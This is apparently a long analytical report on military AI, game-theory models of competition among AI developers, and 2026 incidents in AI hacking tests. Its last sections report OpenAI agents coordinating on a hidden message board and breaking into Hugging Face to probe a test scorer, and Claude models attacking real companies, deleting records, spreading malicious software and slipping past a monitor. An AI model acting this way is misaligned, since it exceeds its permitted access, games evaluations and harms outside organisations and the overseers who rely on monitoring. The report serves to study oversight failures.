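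In Ukraine, both sides have used AI to recognise targets, guide drones and resist jamming, but neither had fielded fully autonomous swarms when Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in 2024 that the country's Avengers system, which scans drone video, flagged about 12,000 Russian targets a week. This is a wartime government's claim about its own weapon, and some flagged targets may not be real. Even at that rate, checking each target for one minute would take 200 hours a week, or about five full-time staff. Many military decisions leave time for a human check, even if missile defence does not.

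Outsiders know less about China. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted that "intelligent warfare" was coming, but China keeps secret how much autonomy its forces allow. The White House memorandum claims that America's competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, without giving evidence in its public text. At United Nations talks in 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them narrowly, as weapons that nobody can switch off once they start and that can learn to exceed human expectations. This definition comes close to describing a dangerous agent, and it excludes nearly every weapon an army would want to buy.

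In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides for no inspections, and it doesn't cover software that detects an attack or advises a leader how to respond. An agent that gave a president false warnings could cause a nuclear war even if a human made the decision to launch.

American guidance from the same period went further, barring agencies from removing humans from steps critical to the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's 2026 memorandum rescinded that guidance along with the Biden memorandum it belonged to, and the new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Other rules or the classified annex may still cover nuclear launches, so the policy on them may not have changed.

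### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a military cares most about deciding for itself how it uses AI. While negotiating a $200 million contract, Anthropic wanted to keep safeguards against using its Claude models in autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. The Pentagon rejected any limits set by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In February 2026 the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, using powers intended to protect military systems from sabotage.

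Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the designation. In August she found it "illegal and baseless", as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports. But in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation that the Pentagon had made under another rule. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic was still considering further review.

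Anthropic and the government both based their arguments on reliability. Anthropic said AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Government lawyers replied that Anthropic's restrictions might disable military systems during an operation. To a commander, a model that refuses an order in battle has failed, whatever the reason. The appeals court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

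The Pentagon evidently does not want AI it cannot control, which is some evidence that militaries are not indifferent to the problem. But its complaint was about a supplier that could refuse its requests. The White House memorandum later required that no company be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind during a war. It also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous flaw in its model could not switch off the military's copies without first convincing the government.

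The dispute also shows that one company's restraint may achieve little. The Pentagon has contracts with several of Anthropic's rivals and can replace a reluctant supplier, though not immediately. Claude was so deeply embedded that the military was still using it in March to support the bombing campaign in Iran, The Week reports. If a military cannot quickly remove a model it has publicly called a security risk, it might also be slow to remove one that has begun to misbehave.

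### The Manhattan Trap

The incentives change if a government believes that the first state to build superintelligence will be able to dominate all others. Some Americans have used this belief to argue for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. But they argue that these assumptions make a race too dangerous to run.

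They first argue that seeking a decisive advantage could lead to war. To be decisive, an advantage would have to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, so a rival that saw it coming would fear for its existence. The rival might attack the data centres before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. It might instead steal the research, as the Soviet Union did from the Manhattan Project. Good security makes theft harder but gives the rival more reason to attack.

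Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a race to superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely if it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might believe it could win, but that requires a close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

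A state that avoided war could still lose control of the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that if AI would give a decisive advantage, losing control would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. The advantage would probably be decisive only if the system improved extremely quickly, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. During such rapid improvement, safety methods that worked on earlier versions might fail, with little time to invent new ones.

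Even a controlled system would be dangerous to the country that built it. The few people in charge of it could overpower their fellow citizens as easily as they could overpower foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A democracy that won the race to protect itself from foreign dictators might become a dictatorship.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. Their example uses these payoffs, shown here for one state:

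| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, the printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, which contradicts the description of the game.) In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Here, with these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine, or about 11%. Inspections would therefore not have to be perfect, though whether they are feasible is a separate question about arms control.

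However, the 11% depends heavily on the payoffs. The example makes being left behind (0) only slightly worse than a race (1), which fits badly with the assumption that governments fear domination above all. If being left behind is worth −100 and the other payoffs stay the same, the state needs to be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back. If a race is also worth −90, because it would probably end in war or loss of control, the required confidence drops to about 56%. The argument is strongest for governments that think racing is nearly as bad as being left behind.

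The argument from numbers also applies to trust, because each additional rival makes it harder for a state to be sure that nobody else is racing. Suppose a state needs to be 93% sure of this to hold back, and is 95% sure that each rival is not racing. It can hold back if it has one rival, but if it has two and their choices are independent, it is only about 90% sure that neither is racing, so it races.

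To hold back, governments also have to believe in the dangers. Katzke and Futerman describe a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, with an equally bad result. On these numbers, the United States would build it. If it added a 15% chance that the project would start a war, the total risk of building would be 23.5%, and holding back would be safer. But leaders who put the chance of losing control at 1% and the chance of war at 2% would see little reason to stop. As Shulman and Armstrong argued, such leaders are also the most likely to be ahead in the race.

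The trap may also not apply to the route militaries are actually taking. Agencies that adopt a slightly better model each year don't have to believe AI will give them a decisive advantage, and no single step would give a rival much reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. They also think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military systems look similar and both sides will use AI widely. Even if their argument persuaded every government, militaries could still end up with dangerous agents through gradual upgrades.

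### Smaller wars

Most writing on AI and war is about the United States and China, but Kempkey and colleagues consider other conflicts, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. One dataset lists 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Countries at war may be less patient than countries that only fear war, so the first deployment of an agent that isn't ready could happen in one of these conflicts.

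A government that is losing a war may deploy an agent without making it safer if the safety work would take time or reduce the agent's performance. Suppose that in peacetime a new agent would cut a country's chance of defeat from 5% to 2%, and that losing control of the agent would be as bad as defeat. The country gains by deploying it only if the chance of losing control is below about 3%. If the country is already at war and the agent would cut its chance of defeat from 50% to 20%, an equally cautious government could accept a chance of losing control of up to about 38%, roughly twelve times as high.

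Kempkey and colleagues also worry about what an agent may do once a country has deployed it. A long war leaves a state with fewer officials and officers, so it may let AI systems take over intelligence, coordination and some decisions. A misaligned agent would then have better information and more power, with fewer people watching it. But AI could instead help officials keep better records and supervise more closely.

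Mistakes might also be harder to catch in a war zone. Inspectors may not know what is happening there, or may be unable to tell an AI failure from enemy action or human error. Even if they identified the cause, there might be no one with both the authority and the physical access to shut the system down. Several armies' agents could also interact in ways that none of their makers had tested, which is close to Perrow's description of a normal accident. Satellite images and AI monitoring could make some of these problems easier to detect, but wouldn't guarantee that anyone could stop them.

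All of this depends on whether smaller states and armed groups can get sufficiently capable agents, perhaps by downloading open-weight models. Simpler weapons have spread. Mexican cartels, for example, carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022. But Kempkey and colleagues write that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has moved between conflicts so far.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their work and do not try to quantify it. They do not know whether making systems safer will reduce performance much, and they accept that war may make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because failures in battle have such serious consequences. They are also unsure whether smaller wars would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition in AI already creates.

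## Does more competition make each developer less careful?

The yearly per-actor risk, p, is fixed in the formula for the chance of at least one failure. But a developer that fears a rival will release first may cut its testing short, so p could depend on the number of rivals. Ten developers, each with a p of 0.1%, have a 26% chance of at least one failure over thirty years. If competition triples each developer's risk, the chance is 59%. If competition halves it, the chance is 14%.

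Economists study this kind of question with games, simplified models in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own. Most games about AI races treat a failure as a catastrophe that hits every player, so they do not separate deploying a dangerous agent from the catastrophe that might follow. The players are usually careful because they fear the shared catastrophe. Developers who expected to catch a dangerous agent in time would have less reason to be careful than the players in these games.

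### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

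Enmity is how much a team minds losing to another team. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity if another team's AI succeeds. So a team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader can afford some safety because it is ahead, but if it takes too much, the runner-up will overtake it. Call the leader's safety s, its lead in capability d and the enmity e. To overtake, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to just below s − d, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). These are equal when

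s = d / e

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose any more safety than that, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it.

Adding teams makes the lead smaller. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best and the second-best of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity, the leader's average safety is then 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. With five teams, halving the enmity brings the risk back to 67%, which helps about as much as removing three teams.

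Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A team without this information cannot tell whether the race is close enough for a small cut in safety to win it.

In this model, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Weak teams cut corners and strong ones don't need to, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. With capabilities between 0 and 1, it rises from 56% to 72%. The effect of extra teams therefore depends partly on how much speed a developer can gain by neglecting safety, and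 the model includes no data on that.

The race ends when one team builds the first powerful AI, so extra teams add danger only by making the winner hurry. Shulman and Armstrong described an arms race like this.

### A prize and a common danger

In Gan's model, laboratories choose how fast to go rather than how safe to be. Each decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A larger share lets the laboratory reach the goal sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the hazard.

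He calculates a hurdle, the amount of hazard one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. Suppose a month's delay by all N laboratories would cut the total hazard by V. Each laboratory accounts for an equal share of the hazard, so one that delays alone cuts it by only V/N.

A month's delay also has two costs for the laboratory. Its profits arrive later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. It also becomes less likely to win the prize. How much less depends on κ, a measure of how strongly the prize depends on timing, and on π, the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake. In an even race, a month's delay costs a laboratory κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff. It will accept the delay only if

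V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

If a common rule delays every laboratory by one month, the delay removes the full V and no laboratory's chance of winning changes, so the hurdle is only r.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, π at 0.5 for three laboratories, and κ at 0.075. At that value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle for three racing laboratories is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

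| | Hurdle per month | Computing spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four laboratories racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 75% for three laboratories is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three laboratories would spend the 50% he assumed. Only the comparison with the other rows comes from the model, so these figures should not be read as forecasts. If the catastrophe risk for three laboratories is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%, and the racing hurdle is 1.7% a month. If the race would take less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three laboratories choose 50%.

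The row for four laboratories is also weak because the model ignores income from customers during the race. This lets the laboratories spend 95% of their computing power on capability and 5% on safety, with none left for customers. Real companies need income from customers to pay for their chips, so they would probably stop well short of 95%.

The result also depends on how Gan assigns the hazard. The table uses his main version, in which the laboratories divide a fixed total. If each laboratory adds its own hazard, his formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three, each laboratory becomes slightly more willing to wait, because its chance of the prize shrinks compared with the business it would keep anyway. The total risk still rises, so more competition can make the world less safe even if each developer becomes more careful.

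Gan also calculates that if one of three laboratories cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, a drop only 27% as large as the common rule would bring. Requiring all three to devote 25% of their computing power to safety also has a limited effect. They put the remaining 75% into capability, and the risk falls to 54%. The same safety requirement combined with a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

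He argues that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow down to the pace of the common rule. This seems to conflict with the earlier point that open-weight models increase the number of actors, but he assumes a fixed group of laboratories and complete, instant publication. Real developers publish late and keep some research private, and he leaves out foreign rivals who would also read the findings.

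### Models in which rivals add caution

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the economist Mattias Polborn gets the opposite result about the number of rivals. The paper begins with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn doubts that anyone could know the chance so exactly, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right model.

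In his own model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe for everyone. A lone developer has no reason to take any risk, because it wins anyway. When there are two developers, each has a reason to loosen its restrictions a little more than the other.

All the developers end up with the same restrictions, at the level set by the developer that most wants to win. The danger depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a developer that is stricter than its rivals gives up strength without making anybody safer.

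Suppose winning is worth v times as much as a catastrophe would cost, and a developer's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology. If each loosening adds the same amount of risk, the lowest risk that N developers can settle on is given by

risk / (1 − risk) = v(N − 1) / (N(N + v))

The table uses v = 0.5. The last column changes one of Polborn's assumptions by giving each developer's technology its own unknown threshold, independent of the others.

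| Developers | Risk each one takes | Total risk, one shared threshold | Total risk, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 9% | 17% |
| 5 | 7% | 7% | 30% |
| 10 | 4% | 4% | 34% |

Adding a second developer increases the danger, but each one after that makes the others more careful, because a slight advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are many competitors. The loss from a catastrophe doesn't shrink in the same way, since, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead" no matter how many others die.

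If developers share a threshold, their risks are fully correlated, so the total risk is no higher than the risk from one developer. If their thresholds are separate, each developer faces the same trade-off and takes the same risk as it would with a shared threshold, but the risks accumulate. Going from two developers to ten then doubles the total risk, even though each developer is more than twice as careful.

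Even with a shared threshold, Polborn's reassuring result describes only the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because a developer that keeps its restrictions achieves nothing if all the others have dropped theirs. The result also requires that nobody values winning more than they fear the catastrophe. The risk can still be very high if a small advantage greatly improves a developer's odds of winning. If a 1% stronger technology improved a developer's odds against a rival by about 10% rather than 1%, two developers would accept a risk of 50% instead of 9%.

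Polborn also assumes that no newcomer is more eager to win than the most eager existing developer. Suppose two developers have a v of 0.5, and a third joins that values winning as much as it fears a catastrophe. The shared risk rises from 9% to 14%, because the other two loosen their restrictions to match. Newcomers will probably differ from the existing developers, so a larger group is more likely to include a more reckless one. This could easily outweigh the extra caution.

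### When the danger is large enough to stop a race

In the models discussed so far, developers make one choice and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capabilities do at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

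Suppose a month of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits by about 4% and lowers its rival's by about 2%. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances half as fast as full-speed development, and that the hazard beyond the safe limit is constant. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each gains an extra half-month's worth of capability every month. This raises each firm's profit growth by half of 4% − 2%, or 1 percentage point a month. If the hazard is below 1% a month, racing is worth the danger to both firms, and no agreement to keep to the safe pace can last.

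If the hazard is above 2% a month, both firms always racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. A leading firm that keeps to the safe pace for a while loses 2 percentage points a month of profit growth (half of 4%) but avoids a larger hazard, so it gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. If the hazard is between 1% and 2%, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

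Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety knowledge advances at 90% of full speed, the safe pace is only slightly slower than racing, so the two limits fall from 1% and 2% a month to 0.2% and 0.4%.

These results assume that each firm can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that hide their progress for a fixed time, as companies do when they use a new model internally before releasing it. If the firms in the example discount future profits by 3% a month, a hazard of 1.5% supports restraint as long as each firm's progress is revealed within about 31 months. With a hazard of 1.1%, it has to be revealed within about five months. If a firm could race in secret for longer, its lead would be worth more to it than continued restraint by both firms. With a hazard above 2%, restraint can survive any delay, but any delay also makes it possible for both firms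 to race.

Information about rivals therefore has opposite effects in two of the models. In the 2013 race, teams choose their safety once, and a team that knows a rival is close cuts corners. When firms can respond to each other, knowing what a rival is doing lets a firm punish it for breaking a truce. AI companies seem closer to the second situation, since they release several models a year and follow each other's releases closely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could help by tracking models before release.

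Their model has only two firms, so it cannot show how adding a third would change the result. It also assumes the firms know the hazard. Firms respond to the risk they perceive, so if the true hazard is 3% a month and both think it is 0.5%, they will race. AI developers could easily make this mistake, given how much they disagree about the danger.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how much danger a developer thinks it would add by going faster. In the main version of Gan's model, each of N laboratories counts only 1/N of the hazard it creates, so each has less reason to wait as more join. In Polborn's model, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends on whichever developer has gone furthest. A developer that goes beyond the others therefore creates all of the extra danger and has to weigh all of it.

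The models also differ in how much a small lead helps. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score wins everything, however small its lead, so with more teams the runner-up is closer and the winner is more dangerous. In Polborn's contest, a small lead only improves a team's odds of winning, and improves them less when there are many rivals.

Polborn has since worked on a model with a less reassuring result. Gan reports that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Polborn found in May 2026 that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Gan instead assumes that each new laboratory brings its own computing power. Both assumptions are plausible, but for different newcomers. A start-up founded by former staff of a large company may divide existing talent, whereas a new state programme adds resources.

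The argument from numbers probably depends most on whether a newcomer's agent would have the same flaws as the other developers' agents. If it would, the newcomer affects the risk only by changing how careful the others are, and in these models it could make them either more or less careful.

### If somebody will deploy anyway

Finance researcher David Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Tan considers two players, each of whom could be the first to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets nearly all the benefit if the AGI works as intended, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it doesn't.

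Suppose deployment costs 10, the AGI is 90% likely to be safe, and each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Each player's expected loss from a catastrophe is 100 whoever deploys, so it doesn't affect whether a player prefers to lead or follow. A player prefers to lead if 90% of the prize is more than the deployment cost of 10, which means a prize above about 11. But leading has a positive expected value only if 90% of the prize is more than 110, the deployment cost plus the expected loss, which means a prize above about 122. Between those two prizes, in the range Tan calls the suicide region, both players want to deploy first even though the winner expects a net loss.

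A worse catastrophe only makes the region larger. If each player would lose 10,000, the upper limit rises to about 1,122 and the lower limit stays at 11. Sharing the prize would help more. In the first example, the region disappears if the follower gets about 48% of the benefits, but a company or government that expects to win would be reluctant to promise a nearly equal split.

The argument assumes that somebody will deploy. With a prize of 50, deploying first (−65) is better than following (−100), but if neither player deploys, both get 0. A player that trusts its rival to wait therefore does best by waiting too, which makes this a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. Tan reports that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025) found restraint to be stable when the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first. He replies that they model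 players who have not started racing, whereas he models players who already expect each other to speed up. The distinction is fair, but it means that Tan assumes the distrust that produces his result.

He also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI is 95% likely to be safe and its rival's only 90%. Deploying first halves its expected loss from a catastrophe, from 100 to 50. That reduction exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so the developer would want to go first even if its AGI earned nothing. If both developers think they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong, but both have this reason to hurry, and it grows stronger with the size of the catastrophe they fear.

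### People in an idealised race

All these models assume that players calculate well, which real people may not do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 paid volunteers recruited online. They paired the volunteers and asked each volunteer to play a company developing a new technology.

In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more in every round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them.

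The winner could then lose everything. This was more likely the more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept its smaller earnings without this risk.

Unsafe play might spread even though both players do better when both are safe, because being the only safe player is much worse than racing too. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose safe development get 59 units each. If both always choose unsafe development, each can expect about 27. A player who stays safe while the other races gets only about 5.

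Fernández Domingos and Han had announced in advance that they expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it didn't significantly predict them.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest was a link between the rival's last move and the player's next choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

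The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis. If position had no real effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 5% of the time. In another version, which leaves out the player's first choice, the estimate is smaller and that probability rises to 11%. For players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, being behind was associated with slightly fewer unsafe choices. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

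Even the stronger pattern does not prove that one player's recklessness causes the other's. Each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the effect of a single move as causal. The pattern does fit a common finding in other repeated games, that many people copy the other player's last move.

### Language models in races with more players

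The experiment with people always had two players, so it did not directly test the effect of adding rivals. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) gave versions of the same game to seven language models in races with two to five players. In the races with three to five, unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed from model to model.

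Adding players also changed the payoffs in each round. If everyone chose safe development, each player earned about 0.33 units a round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 units in a group of five. People who played less safely in groups of five may have been reacting to the loss rather than to the number of rivals. The researchers say their comparison does not isolate the effect of one more player.

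The researchers also tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate what a choice was worth. Some made different choices when the researchers relabeled the two options without changing the game. So the results are weak evidence of how these models would behave in another competition, and even weaker evidence of how people who run AI companies would behave.

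### What games can show about real developers

The mathematical models are useful for testing whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In them, competition does not always make every developer less careful, and a shared danger may not make any of them more careful. The models cannot be used to estimate p, because they depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as how decisive a short lead would be.

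Experiments add evidence about behaviour, but their conditions differ greatly from those of real AI development. A volunteer who chooses unsafe development risks only their own earnings from a short game, while a developer that deploys a dangerous agent also puts other people at risk. That could make the developer more careful, if its staff care about those people, or less careful, since it doesn't bear the whole loss. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that real races have many participants, who face regulators and have reputations to protect. Companies can also talk to each other, and each decision passes through managers, engineers and lawyers who may disagree.

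The finding most likely to apply to AI companies is that the volunteers responded to what a rival had just done. If companies do the same, one company's shortcut would tend to raise p at several companies at the same time. A company that visibly took more care might lower p at the others. To check this, researchers would need to compare how long companies test their models before and after a rival's release, and measure how often they delay a launch when a competitor doesn't.

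## How have AI developers behaved so far under this pressure?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of how well the agents could hack. Both companies then paused part of their training, although each had rivals at almost the same stage. These events are better evidence about real developers than games with volunteers are, but there are only a few, and most of the details come from the companies themselves.

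### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website researchers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. A longer technical report by OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories, used an account at a second, unnamed company, and took over an application belonging to a customer of a third company.

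METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

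Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already had the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had found them. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents read the messages, wrote that the plan was unethical, and left.

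OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents were breaking the rules by reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents were back on the internet. The leaders who handled the July problem did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

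Hugging Face was the first to report the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, when agents were deep inside its research systems. On 20 July its staff connected the two events and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the attack the next day, ten days after the attack began.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. One detail in OpenAI's account supports this. The company already had a system that checks agents' written reasoning for misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

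METR's investigation covers the agents better than it covers OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say the report leaves out nothing important beyond the omissions they point out. They also admit that they made some editing decisions to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier warnings or its response, so OpenAI is the main source for those.

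The attack on Hugging Face was not the only case. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Anthropic's four cases

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The contractor Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

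In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to gain further access. In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

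Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day the search began, notified the organisations four days later, and published its findings on 30 July. But the earliest of the three cases dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case that its search had missed, dating from January and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September, about eight months after it happened. A search of 481 million records then found nothing else as serious.

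The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these cases. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI, a close competitor, had found a problem. But Anthropic did act on OpenAI's warning within two days, which is encouraging.

On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the case cannot be blamed on a mistaken connection.

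Anthropic also revised its explanation of what went wrong. In July it thought the cases were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models' written reasoning mostly treated the real systems as part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the test, adding clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

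Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this serious. One set of its new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat it as having no real stakes. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it does not know whether this improvement carries over to the outside world.

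### What the failures show about the argument

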